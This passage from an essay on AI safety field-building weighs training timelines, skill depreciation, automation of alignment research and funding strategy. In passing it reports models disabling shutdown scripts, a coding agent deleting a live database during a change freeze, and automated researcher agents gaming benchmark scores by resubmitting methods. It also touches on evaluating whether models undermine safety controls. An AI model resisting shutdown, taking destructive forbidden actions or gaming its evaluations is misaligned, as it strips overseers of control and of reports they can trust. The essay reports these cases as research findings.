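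Snodin and Kinniment's data are consistent with money being necessary but not sufficient. Before becoming self-sustaining, all eight successful fields had at least $1 million a year (in 1990 dollars) from funders who accepted a high risk of failure, but some took more than ten years to get there. The two unsuccessful fields also had such funding for a decade or more, but they lacked early prototypes and acceptance by mainstream scientists.

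Funders can influence whether other scientists accept a new field. Muehlhauser also studied atomically precise manufacturing and cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope of reviving them. Advocates of both courted the public before they had done much technical work, and disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields, who became hostile. AI safety ran a similar risk while it was mostly a subject for philosophers and online forums. Fellowships and grants that produce papers machine learning researchers respect may therefore speed up the field by more than the papers' findings alone would.

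Funders have less control over the discovery that makes a subject easy to work on. Krauss (2025), in *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, traced the origins of more than 350 fields to new methods and tools. Shor's algorithm had this effect on quantum computing, and language models that anyone can test have probably done the same for much of AI safety. Funders can still watch for the effects of such a discovery. According to Kinniment's *Self sustaining fields literature review*, simple signs, such as a change in the average age of cited papers, can predict with some accuracy which areas will grow rapidly within three years.

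Funding can also keep capable people working on a subject until the discovery comes, as CIFAR's did for neural networks. Singh and colleagues found that the first papers in a field tend to come from small teams of early-career researchers who publish across many subjects. A funder who wants to start a subfield may do better to back several such teams than one large centre. A centre can come later, when there is an agreed body of work to teach.

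## How much of today's training survives a change in how AI is built?

When AI safety research moved from reinforcement-learning agents to language models, findings about particular systems lost their value fastest, while the problems researchers had described stayed relevant much longer. Training that loses half its usefulness every five years loses 38% of its expected value if the median time to TAI is three years, and 80% if it is twenty. Automation could reduce the value of training even faster, especially for skills in running experiments that a computer can score.

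### What can lose value

Training gives people five kinds of things that can age:

- Findings about particular models, such as which inputs fool a certain system, lose most of their value when people stop using that system.
- Engineering skills, such as getting a certain type of model to train reliably, lose value when the tools change.
- Concepts and problem statements, such as the idea that an AI might resist being switched off, stay useful as long as the problem can arise.
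- Research judgement ages if it depends on habits that suited older systems.
- Networks and reputation help people find jobs, collaborators and money, but they weaken when colleagues leave or an institution closes.

### From game-playing agents to language models

Before 2020, much technical safety research was about reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible, usually in a video game or a small simulated world. A smaller group worked on decision theory, the study of how an ideal agent should choose. OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022 drew most of the field towards language models, which learn a great deal from text before anyone trains them to pursue a goal. Three older lines of research show what survived.

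The most successful method was learning from human preferences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of an agent and asked which was better. They trained a second model to predict the answers, then rewarded the agent for behaviour that this model rated highly. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019, and by 2022 OpenAI was using it to train its models to follow instructions.

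The simulated robots were no longer needed, and some of the engineering soon became unnecessary too. In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate predictor or reinforcement learning. The basic idea of training on comparisons is still in use. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to make language models less inclined to seek power. Of the methods the agents proposed, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly Rafailov's version.

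Research on side effects did worse. Researchers wanted to stop agents from causing needless damage, such as a robot knocking over a vase because going around it would take longer. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed penalising an agent for making situations unreachable (*Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, 2018). Alexander Turner and colleagues instead penalised changes in the agent's ability to achieve other goals (*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, 2019). Both teams used tiny grid worlds, where a program can calculate these penalties. Nobody seems to train leading language models with either one, probably because an agent working on a company's computers faces far too many possible situations for the calculation.

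The problem itself came back in July 2025, when a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. Turner also remained productive after changing methods. In 2023 he helped develop activation steering, which adjusts a language model's internal state while it generates text. Anthropic reports that its automated researchers used activation steering to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In 2025, Turner and Rohin Shah, the CHAI graduate who had changed topic partway through his doctorate, co-wrote a paper on training models to avoid sycophancy and resist attempts to get around their safety rules.

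Decision theory has had the least practical use. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is about how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice, perhaps because they have a copy of its program. In January 2024 the institute announced that it would prioritise policy and communications over technical research. By later that year, decision theory had become a subject to test models on instead of a plan for building them. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues gave language models puzzles about such predicted choices and found that more capable models tended to favour an older rival of functional decision theory.

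An older question from the same institute has proved more relevant to current models. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares and colleagues tried to design an agent that would not resist being switched off, but did not find a satisfactory design. Palisade Research reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) that several models sometimes disabled a script that was about to turn them off. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that, in the setup they examined, the resistance disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. Both groups were working on the question *Corrigibility* had posed, though neither needed its mathematics.

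In all three cases, facts about the old systems became outdated fastest, followed by the skills needed to build them. The problem statements lasted best, although researchers went years without running experiments on side effects and shutdown in the systems that now matter. Judgement is harder to trace, and these cases probably make it look too durable. Turner and Shah are easy to find because they adapted, but it is hard to find someone who spent three years on grid worlds and then left the field. Reputation probably looks too durable for the same reason, since it helps only those who stay.

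### How fast skills age elsewhere

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly safety training becomes outdated, but economists have studied technical jobs in general. *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) compares the skills listed in American job advertisements in 2007 and 2019. It counts a skill as new if it had appeared or become at least 20 times as common, and obsolete if it had disappeared or become at most a fifth as common. In computer and mathematical jobs, 47% of the 2019 advertisements listed at least one new skill, compared with less than 20% in fields such as education and law. About 16% of the 2007 advertisements for computer and mathematical jobs listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019.

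That is much slower than a five-year half-life, which would destroy 81% of a skill set's value in 12 years. But the study counts a skill as obsolete only when employers have almost stopped asking for it, and a skill can lose much of its value before then. The data also end before language models became common at work.

The wage advantage of technical graduates also declines slowly. Computer science and engineering graduates earned about 45% more than most other graduates early in their careers, but only 33% more by age 50. Deming and Noray explain this by noting that workers in fast-changing jobs must keep learning new skills as their old ones become obsolete. Employers asked for new skills about as often when advertising for experienced technical workers as when advertising for beginners. Because wages also reflect what people have learned since graduating, the decline in the wage advantage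 understates how fast their original training becomes outdated.

Learning a replacement skill can be quick. Deming and Noray cite a study of programmers who used Adobe Flash, a tool for web animation that Apple refused to support. Demand for the skill soon collapsed, but the programmers' wages did not suffer because they learned other skills. A safety researcher who can already train one kind of model may likewise need only months to learn another.

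Academic knowledge ages at different rates in different subjects. According to Deming and Noray, *Obsolescence of knowledge and career publication profiles* (McDowell, 1982) found that citations to older work fell off faster in physics and chemistry than in history and English. *Cited Half-Life of the Journal Literature* (Davis and Cochran, 2015) found a mean half-life of 6.5 years across 13,455 journals, so half of the citations to a typical journal were to articles no older than that. This is closer to the five-year assumption, but it measures attention rather than how long knowledge stays useful. People may stop citing a paper because everyone has absorbed its main idea, and recent papers get a larger share of citations in a fast-growing field just because there are more of them.

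Skills also fade when people stop using them. *Human Capital Depreciation and Returns to Experience* (Dinerstein, Megalokonomou and Yannelis, 2022) estimates from students' test scores that Greek teachers' skill declined by 4.3% for each year they spent without formal employment, which implies a half-life of about 16 years. *Interrupted Work Careers* (Mincer and Ofek, 1980) found that wages grow quickly when people return to work after a break but never fully catch up. This loss matters for a safety researcher who leaves and comes back, but the skills of someone who keeps working are more likely to lose value because the field changes.

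A five-year half-life therefore seems pessimistic for the whole career of someone who keeps learning. It is more reasonable for technical AI training that someone never updates.

### Adding depreciation to the formula

Depreciation is the yearly loss in usefulness of what someone has learned. Suppose this loss happens at a constant rate d after training ends. The earlier formula for the value of training, which divided by the yearly chance of TAI, k, then becomes:

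value = q × exp(−kL) / (k + d)

As before, q is a person's yearly output when they finish training and L is the length of the training. Ageing removes a share d / (k + d) of the value, which is the same as:

share lost = median years to TAI / (median years to TAI + half-life)

The half-lives below are guesses based on the three research lines, and they assume that nobody updates their knowledge.

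| What someone has learned | Half-life (guess) | Value lost, 3-year median | Value lost, 10-year median | Value lost, 20-year median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings about particular models | 2 years | 60% | 83% | 91% |
| Engineering skills | 5 years | 38% | 67% | 80% |
| Research judgement, networks and reputation | 10 years | 23% | 50% | 67% |
| Concepts and problem statements | 20 years | 13% | 33% | 50% |

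The ageing of knowledge matters most on long timelines because people use what they learned for more years. With a three-year median, those who finish training in time work for an average of only about four years before TAI arrives, so little of their knowledge becomes outdated. With a twenty-year median, they work for an average of 29 years.

Depreciation affects the choice between a doctorate and a fellowship only if they teach skills that lose value at different rates. Suppose the skills from a fellowship have a half-life of three years and those from a doctorate have one of ten. With a ten-year median, the doctorate is then worthwhile even if its graduates start out only 0.6 times as productive as fellows. If the half-lives are reversed, because the doctorate was a narrow specialisation in a method that people then abandon, graduates have to start out 3.0 times as productive. The British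 training centre that focused on model-based AI ran this risk.

The formula doesn't account for knowledge going out of date during training. If a student learns steadily for five years and knowledge has a five-year half-life, only 72% of it is still useful at graduation, compared with 97% after a half-year fellowship. With a median AI timeline of ten years, including this loss raises the productivity a doctorate needs to deliver from 1.4 to 1.8 times that of a fellowship.

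People can also slow the loss by continuing to learn. If someone with a ten-year median spends a tenth of their time learning and this raises the half-life of their training from five years to ten, the expected value of their career rises by 35%. With a three-year median, it rises by only 11%.

### Automation as a second loss

Automation reduces the value of a skill however recently someone learned it, because AI can do the same work for less. A doctoral student can therefore lose the value of a skill before graduating. If automation removes the value of a skill at a constant rate a, the formula becomes:

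value = q × exp(−(k + a)L) / (k + a + d)

Automation reduces the value of learning that skill, much as an earlier arrival of TAI would. If the skill loses half its value to automation every five years and the median for TAI is ten years, a doctorate that mainly teaches it has to make someone 2.5 times as productive as a fellowship would, compared with 1.4 times without automation.

Some safety research is already easy to automate. Chen and colleagues used AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 as automated alignment researchers to fix ten known failures in language models, including deception, sycophancy and unsupported claims. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate evaluator scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks, and the agents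 shared their findings before trying again. They weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. According to Anthropic, the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. For every failure, the leading method also improved on the original model's score on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

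Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours per idea. The agents beat the best human idea for every failure, after an average of 6.4 hours. At about $4 an hour per agent, a full 48-hour run by five agents cost up to $960, not counting the computing power for training, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

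The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not test and improve their ideas, which is most of what researchers normally do. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck raised it. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved safety and passed the check on general abilities, which one or two trial runs might have revealed. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people 20%, but the human figure is an average of six people's proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

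It is also unclear how long the improvements last, because the researchers didn't test them after extensive further training on other tasks. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

Even so, a newcomer whose main skill is raising a model's score on a safety benchmark now competes with AI agents that can do this cheaply. In an earlier case, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its agents had outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Employers already expect AI to take over much routine junior work.

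### Do people still have to direct and judge the work?

Supporters of long training can reply that automation makes research judgement more valuable. In March, Africa (2026) predicted in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that AI would do nearly all well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months. But he did not expect AI to replace human judgement within 18 months in choosing research directions or turning vague concerns into precise questions. He therefore thinks funders should invest in senior researchers with good research taste and stop paying for people who mainly implement ideas.

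*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* gives a similar order. It rates ten research areas by how much AI could speed them up, and alignment theory came last, with 4.0 out of 10. Tests for dangerous capabilities scored 5.9, the highest in safety. The gap is that small only because theory needs little computing power, and without that factor the scores would be 1.6 and 5.2. But the ratings are based on about a week's work and combine one person's judgement with that of AI models.

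The experiment by Chen and colleagues gives the reply mixed support. Agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did equally well, so human advice on how to fix a failure made no detectable difference once a benchmark existed. But people had chosen the ten failures and decided what would count as success. The experiment didn't test whether agents could do this, which is closer to what Africa means by judgement.

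Checking automated research may be harder than directing it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes vague tasks whose results are hard to check, so automated research could contain systematic errors that both people and AI agents miss. A company might then wrongly believe that its next model is safe. This is a reason to want people who can judge research well, but training may not make them good enough to catch these errors. Nobody seems to have shown that researchers with a doctorate catch more of them than former fellows do.

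One person would need 40 full-time weeks to check all 1,601 methods in the experiment, reading each for an hour. Chen and colleagues gave most of this work to AI monitors, which people then have to trust or check. If the monitors are reliable, a few experienced people may be able to direct a great deal of research, and the field will need fewer new researchers.

The reply also holds better for people who already have good judgement than for those starting to acquire it. Africa's 18 months end in September 2027, while a student who began a doctorate in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2031 or 2032. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will probably surpass the best human researchers during 2027, that student's judgement may never be scarce. But if automation doesn't get beyond work that a benchmark can score, judgement could be the most valuable thing the doctorate provides.

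Problem statements may keep their value in both cases. Even an unfinished research agenda gives automated researchers a question that people chose, so the field depends less on their judgment of what matters. So a student who spends the first two years of a doctorate making one vague safety concern precise could produce something useful before graduating, even if AI does the experiments.

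## What field-building is still worth doing if transformative AI is a few years away?

If TAI is about three years away, the best field-building moves people who already have most of the skills into safety work, such as doctoral students who change topic or engineers who join an evaluation group. Efficient short fellowships can justify the resources they use within that time. Programmes for school pupils, new undergraduates and new doctoral students mostly can't, so the case for them depends on the chance that TAI comes later.

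### Does slow investment keep its value?

Someone whose median forecast for transformative AI is three years away still gives a 50% chance that it arrives later and, if the yearly chance is constant, a 10% chance that it takes at least ten years. In those cases, a field that had stopped recruiting for three years would have to resume growing from 1,100 FTEs, when growth of 40% a year would have brought it to about 3,000.

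Critics reply that work aimed at a late arrival of transformative AI can wait until people know there is time for it, while work aimed at an early arrival can't. This is persuasive for a textbook chapter, which someone could write in 2029, but less so for organisations. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years.

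Slow programmes can also produce useful work before they finish. CHAI published its first paper three months after it launched, and student groups can contribute to policy. Yixiong and Parv report in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that about 12 members of Georgia Tech's AI safety group spent roughly three weeks answering two US government requests for comments on AI strategy. But early work has to justify the time spent supervising it. The model of student programmes used a guess that a doctoral student produces a tenth as much as a professional researcher. If that is right, a supervisor who spends half a day a week on a student gives up about as much research as the student adds.

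A quicker option is to recruit people who are well into their training. Yixiong and Parv estimate that a good first-year undergraduate needs at least two years to gain enough technical skill for a job in industry, while most graduate students only need to refocus their research. This assumes that graduate students are willing to change topic, but the NIH evidence suggests that most scientists stay close to their past work. Companies that want the same people for other jobs can also pay more. The supply of these students is limited too, because someone has to train them first.

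Experience also becomes more valuable because people will need to direct and check automated researchers. But if TAI is three years away, this is a better reason to keep experienced researchers in the field than to train new ones.

Established fields also have credibility that new ones lack. A new field takes many years to earn this on its own, but it can gain credibility sooner with the support of people who are already respected. Student groups have helped persuade professors to sign the Center for AI Safety's public statement on AI risk, according to *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups*, a guide for organisers from early 2025. Coefficient Giving recently approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It made the decision 12 days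 after first speaking with him. It is unclear whether the mathematicians will do useful safety work within three years.

Finally, safety work may continue after TAI arrives, which would give slow investments longer to pay off. This helps only if people can still influence events and add something to what AI can do. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* predicts that the second condition will fail because human safety researchers will be largely obsolete once AI can do 99% of today's fully remote jobs, and it concludes that field-building has a deadline. If automation comes early and progress afterwards is as fast as Forethought expects, people in training would also have little time to catch up, so the argument that slow investments could pay off after TAI is weakest on short timelines.

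### Forethought's comparison of three dates

The most detailed attempt to compare early and late arrival is the note that Forethought published in January 2026. Its three scenarios differ in much more than the date on which companies fully automate AI research:

- By the end of 2027, a leading American company would probably get there first, in a world much like today's. The safety community would have plenty of money but too little time to spend most of it well.
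- By the end of 2035, AI would have had a decade to spread through the economy, and governments would be more used to it. An American project would probably still lead, but a Chinese one might.
- By the end of 2045, China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead. Safety researchers would have had almost 20 more years to learn and recruit, though they might have less influence over the leading projects.

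Leverage, the impact someone can have in a given scenario, leaves out how likely that scenario is, so anyone choosing a strategy has to multiply the two. The note separates two kinds of impact:

impact on takeover = reduction in the chance of an AI takeover × value of the future without a takeover

impact on trajectory = improvement in the future without a takeover × chance of avoiding a takeover

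The first formula includes the value of the future because preventing a takeover achieves less if the world then goes badly for another reason. This value is measured on a scale from 0, a future after an AI takeover, to 1, the best achievable future. Two contributors to the note estimated it by multiplying the probabilities that no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling nearly everything, that no other global catastrophe occurs, that enough people with good values hold power, and that those people don't make serious mistakes about what to value or how to cooperate.

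| Full automation of AI research by the end of | First contributor's estimate | Second contributor's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

On these estimates, reducing the chance of takeover by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 scenario does as much good as reducing it by one point in the 2035 scenario. Forethought thinks researchers and policymakers who already know the subject and can start at once could plausibly achieve the larger reduction. This is less plausible for funders, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend usefully when there is little time to start projects and train people.

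This is why the note favours the short end of its two-to-ten-year window for direct workers trying to prevent AI takeover, and the long end for funders of that work. Work to improve the future in other ways has more leverage on longer timelines because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if it has more time to prepare.

Forethought has less confidence than usual in the methods and conclusions of this rough note. The two contributors' estimates of the value of the future in the 2027 scenario differ about fivefold, mostly because one put the chance that people with good enough values hold power at 57% and the other put it at 16%. The note also contains a small error, because the first contributor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not 0.14. Correcting it reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75% but doesn't change the order of the three dates.

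Like outreach to students, support for candidates for junior political office loses much of its value in the 2027 scenario, since they need years to reach more powerful posts. Such work can still be the better choice if it achieves enough in the 2035 scenario. Suppose, using invented numbers, that direct work reduces the chance of takeover by two units in the 2027 scenario and one in the 2035 scenario, while student outreach reduces it by zero in 2027 and three in 2035. If these are the only two possible dates, outreach is the better choice unless the chance of the early one is above 56% on the first contributor's values, or 61% on the second's. Outreach can therefore be worthwhile even for someone who thinks early arrival is as likely as not.

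### The case for working directly instead

Early arrival of TAI may account for most of the danger, even if it is unlikely. Suppose there is a 30% chance that TAI comes within three years, and the risk of catastrophe is 30% if it does and 5% if it comes later. Early arrival then accounts for 72% of the total risk.

Even if much of the risk comes from transformative AI arriving early, people may not be able to prevent much of that risk. Someone who thinks early arrival almost certainly ends in catastrophe has a reason to concentrate on later dates, when their work could make a difference. So the argument for focusing on early arrival suits people who are fairly optimistic overall and think safety work done quickly can succeed.

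Organisers of AI safety university groups may also achieve more by doing research themselves. One person who had started an AI safety club at college regretted much of the time it took, because they thought their direct work had done far more good. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* reports that many of the most impactful careers from these groups have been those of the organisers. It therefore advises organisers who already do impactful research not to give up research time for the group. However, running a group may have contributed to the organisers' success.

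People had the same argument in 2022. In the discussion of *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, one reader suggested that people worried about short timelines should try to move others out of "meta" work, which includes field-building. Another forum user thought that, if timelines were short, it was already too late to build the movement. By McAleese's counts, the field nearly tripled over the next three years, so people who kept recruiting had time to see results. Their success is weak evidence about the next three years, because TAI is now closer, but it is a reason not to close slow programmes whenever forecasts move earlier.

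### The argument over university groups

This disagreement has the most practical effect on university groups. The original case for them was that they cost little and reach people early. According to *AI safety university groups*, a reading group can attract dozens of participants, many of whom other outreach would have missed. University groups also ranked first in Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey of career influences. An older objection was that fewer than 1% of members could get jobs in AI safety, which makes such a community hard to sustain.

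By early 2025, shorter forecasts had led some organisers to change their plans. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* recommends concentrating on graduate students and skilled researchers who could make a difference within two to three years. It suggests that technically skilled students who can't do so should consider governance, where there is less to learn before reaching the edge of current work. A commenter disagreed about undergraduates, arguing that people with little experience have often produced some of the best safety research, and that undergraduates may look more promising than graduate students over two years.

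The Georgia Tech group made a similar change after the 2024–25 academic year, when it received more than 160 applications for its introductory course and ran 16 discussion groups of six to eight students. Yixiong and Parv estimate that fewer than 20% of participants become engaged members, or at most about 25 people from that year. For 2025–26, the group planned to spend less time training new undergraduates, who would soon learn the skills elsewhere, and more on graduate students and staff.

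The group was also short of mentors, so Georgia Tech professors supervised research projects while experienced student organisers managed them. More than 30 students responded to the first call, and six projects were under way that summer.

An organiser at the University of Chicago defended the slower approach in a reply. The group there gives beginners their first research experience, which the organiser thought brings them about a year closer to qualifying for a job at a safety organisation. A beginner still probably needs at least three years to reach an organisation that does good research. The organiser accepted that this was too slow for the shortest timelines, but thought groups have much more leverage if there are at least five years left. Three Chicago students who took short timelines seriously had left college, so it made sense to plan for transformative AI arriving later when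 working with those who stayed. The organiser admitted to being biased, because they thought it much less likely than most other organisers did that transformative AI would arrive very early.

The figures from Georgia Tech suggest that such groups take little time to run but are slow to produce researchers. The 16 discussion groups met for 90 minutes a week for about six weeks, or roughly 144 hours. If preparation and recruitment triple that to 430 hours, a quarter of a working year, and the course produces one researcher who would not otherwise have entered the field, the yield is about four researchers per person-year, far above the 0.5 assumed earlier. But with a three-year lag, the break-even horizon is still three and a quarter years. Making the group more efficient can shorten that by only a few months, while recruiting people who need one year instead of three shortens it by two years.

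The 2025 advice also shows the harm of being wrong about timelines. It cited Kokotajlo's forecast of a 38% chance of arrival in 2025 or 2026. A first-year student who joined a group in early 2025 and needed two years of training would be ready in early 2027, just as companies are looking for more people to check their work.

### Who will staff the new evaluations?

Demand for outside evaluators, who test AI systems and check how companies manage the risks, rose suddenly in autumn 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with about the same access as employees. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, then made a similar promise. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary White House accord at the end of the month, which includes a pledge to work with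 an outside auditor or evaluator. An Illinois law will require audits of large AI developers from 2028.

The groups that do this work are small, and most are nonprofits. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), nobody has settled who should pay them or how much access they should have. OpenAI began in November with four groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own safety controls (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

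These projects suggest roughly how many people the new commitments need. If each of the six companies in the accord hosted four teams of six year-round, the teams would need 144 people, or about 13% of the field in 2025. Teams might not be able to share staff, because one proposal would bar evaluators from working inside two companies at the same time, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026).

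The number could be much higher. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Together, that is at least $400 million a year, enough to pay for 1,000 people at $400,000 each, including computing and overheads. The cost per person is a guess, and the companies may spend much of the money on other things.

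Training that starts now will supply few of these people before 2028. Experienced staff at companies and government institutes could move within months, but that would take them away from other safety work. OpenAI's rules for assessors include cooling-off periods, which may delay moves between companies and their evaluators. Engineers and security testers from other industries could probably be useful within a year because they only have to learn how AI systems behave. If MATS keeps to its 2026 calendar, someone who joins in summer 2027 and stays for an extension will finish between March and September 2028, a little late for the first audits in Illinois. Most first-year undergraduates won't be ready until 2029 or later.

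New fellows also can't fill the senior posts. An embedded evaluator has to decide what to examine, question the company's staff, and notice what is missing. A former fellow can run tests for someone with these skills, but the people who have them are now busy with assessments and have less time to teach.

Apollo shows why it helps to train people before anyone asks for them. Less than four years after Hobbhahn joined MATS, the company he later founded was sending a team into OpenAI. Evaluators with a track record also get more independence. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control what they publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms.

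Large firms can probably hire fastest, but they have more conflicts of interest. Accenture, for example, runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Training programmes can create a similar conflict, since an evaluator who learned the work on an Anthropic fellowship may later have to assess Anthropic.

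More trained people will also achieve little if companies restrict what they can see. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, thought that only two of OpenAI's four assessors could really talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

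The methods are also weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral student who works on evaluation, said that people can't yet evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. Improving the methods requires slower research as well, some of which doctoral students can do before they graduate.

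### Which forms survive a three-year horizon?

The table applies the earlier break-even formula to each form of field-building. The lags are rounded from earlier sections where possible, and the rest are guesses. The last two columns show how many extra researchers a person-year of field-building must produce to match a year of direct work. The first assumes TAI will certainly arrive in three years, and the second assumes a constant yearly chance of arrival with a median of three years.

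| Form of field-building | Lag | Yield needed if TAI comes in exactly 3 years | Yield needed with a 3-year median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring experienced people into new or growing organisations | 6 months (guess) | 0.4 | 0.26 |
| Moving graduate students and established researchers to safety topics | 1 year | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Short fellowships for people who can already program | 1½ years | 0.7 | 0.33 |
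| Courses and textbooks for people close to a career change | 2 years (guess) | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| University groups for undergraduates | 3 years | Cannot break even | 0.46 |
| New doctorates | 5 years | Cannot break even | 0.73 |
| Outreach to school pupils | 7 years (guess) | Cannot break even | 1.2 |

If the date of transformative AI is certain, only the first four forms of field-building can still be worth doing, and courses must produce at least one researcher for each person-year spent on them. New university centres belong with doctorates if they depend on students they haven't recruited yet, and in the second row if they start with trained researchers.

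If the median forecast for transformative AI is three years away, every form of field-building can break even, but training new doctorates needs nearly three times the yield of hiring experienced people. A cheap university group might reach its break-even yield of 0.46 researchers per person-year. A doctoral programme needs 0.73, which would be harder to reach because each student takes years of supervision. The calculation counts all researchers equally, so it undervalues doctorates if they produce better ones. It also ignores Todd's point that early work may be worth more in a growing field, which would make all the slower forms less valuable.

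The first row depends on having people to lead the organisations. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that shorter timelines have led Coefficient Giving to put more effort into finding founders itself, because many gaps, including the lack of specialised outside auditors, had not attracted good applications. Such searches take much more staff time per dollar than judging applications. MATS's *Coefficient Giving* lists mentors from the foundation for the new MATS founders track.

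Organisers can also shrink a slow programme instead of closing it. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* advises leaders to keep written instructions and train successors, because finding a successor is much easier than restarting a group that has shut down. A few volunteers could keep a reading group going for new undergraduates while the paid staff work with graduate students. If TAI hasn't arrived by 2030, the group will still exist and organisers can expand it.

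## How should a funder divide money between quick and slow investments?

Quick programmes should probably get most of a field-building budget, unless slow ones make researchers far more productive. In a worked example with three possible arrival dates, the best share for fellowships is 59% to 93% if a doctorate makes someone 1.5 times as productive, but 26% to 76% if it makes them three times as productive. In published models of how fast to spend, the best rate is higher when timelines are shorter, but it ranges across models from 5% to 35% of capital a year when the median arrival date is about a decade away.

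### Reasons to act early and reasons to wait

The main reason to wait is that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell which work will help. Ord calls this nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Someone who spends ten years on one approach may find that they worked on the wrong problem, or on one that other people would have solved anyway. Ord thought specialised research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

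Growth is the main reason to act early. Ord guessed that an early hour of movement building could produce a hundred extra hours of work later, since new members recruit others. Training and better strategy also bring more benefit the sooner they come. Ord was least certain about another reason to start soon, which is that some research has to happen in sequence.

The difficulty of foreseeing what AI safety will need matters less for money, advocates, political influence and a broad education in machine learning, because people can redirect them once the problem is clearer.

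In 2014, Ord concluded that people should concentrate on growth and strategy for the next decade and do more specialised research after that. He relied on a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, then 26 years away. That decade is now over, and his own median for TAI is 2038, about 12 years away. His argument therefore supports more direct research today than it did in 2014.

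Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added a reason to prepare for early arrival even if it is unlikely. If AI comes early, fewer people will have had time to work on safety, so each extra year of work matters more. He assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the total work done, so the value of an extra year is proportional to one divided by that total. He then compared work for AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work for AI arriving 20 to 70 years away ("later"):

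value of soon work / value of later work = (chance of soon / chance of later) × (relevance of today's work if soon / relevance if later) × (total work if later / total work if soon)

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. These multiply to 3.3, so by this estimate work for early arrival is about three times as valuable as work for later arrival, even though they thought early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

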